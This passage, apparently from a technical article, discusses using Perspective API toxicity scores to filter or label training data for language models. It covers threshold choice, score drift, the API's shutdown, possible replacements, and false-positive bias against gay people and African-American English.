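A threshold may not transfer to another corpus or another length of text. A limit of 0.1 kept 57% of Welbl and colleagues' C4 documents, but only 35% of NVIDIA's samples scored below it. Text length could explain the difference, but so could the filter for offensive words that C4 had already gone through.

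### A classifier that changes and then closes

Perspective's scores also changed over time, so the same threshold didn't always produce the same labels. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* reports that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to 5,228. Threat scores shifted more than those for any other attribute, which matters for a label such as THREAT.

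Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some prompts with unusual compound swear words rose from below 0.2 to above 0.5. Quantile labels would have kept each group the same size through these changes, but they would still have put the sentence about the football club in the most toxic group in 2020.

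Jigsaw didn't announce every update to Perspective or let users choose an older version. The paper advises researchers to record the date of their scores and to rescore old texts before comparing methods. As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but rescoring will be impossible after it closes on December 31. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

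Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer could run a new classifier on some of these texts and choose the threshold that flags the same share as the Perspective threshold does, though the two classifiers wouldn't always flag the same texts.

Detoxify is one possible replacement. Developers can keep a fixed copy of it, so its scores won't change unexpectedly. But it was trained on Jigsaw's data, and according to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

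### Who gets the false positives

Classifiers produce more false positives on text about some groups than about others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues review later studies that found similar problems with African-American English, reclaimed slurs and German text. Perspective also missed much of the hate directed at minorities.

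A low threshold can turn this bias into a large change in what a generator writes. Suppose it wrongly flags 30% of harmless texts in general but 60% of those that mention gay people. Such texts then become 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 times as common under the non-toxic label, and a model that imitates texts with that label would mention gay people a little over half as often as before. With a higher threshold and false-positive rates of 2% and 6%, the factor would be 0.96, so the model would mention them almost as often as before.

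Welbl and colleagues found that their unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but that filtering raised the loss more for text about the female actors. The loss also rose more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 after the strictest filtering. Training the model further to lower its Perspective scores could therefore teach it to avoid the word instead of avoiding insults. Quark's repeated rounds of scoring and retraining could carry the same risk.

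The bias also affects how toxic a model appears. After filtering, continuations of tweets in African-American English had a toxicity probability of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for continuations of the other tweets. Human raters who judged 100 samples of each found no clear difference in toxicity.

A model trained with labels still learns from wrongly flagged texts, which a filter would remove. But when a user asks for non-toxic text, the model imitates the texts labeled non-toxic, which don't include the wrongly flagged ones. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge Perspective's bias but don't report whether their non-toxic label made the models write less about minorities.

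Before choosing a threshold, a developer can measure the false positive rate for each group and dialect, using texts that people from those groups consider harmless. If the rates differ widely, a higher threshold or a different classifier may be better, even if the non-toxic label then covers slightly more toxic text.
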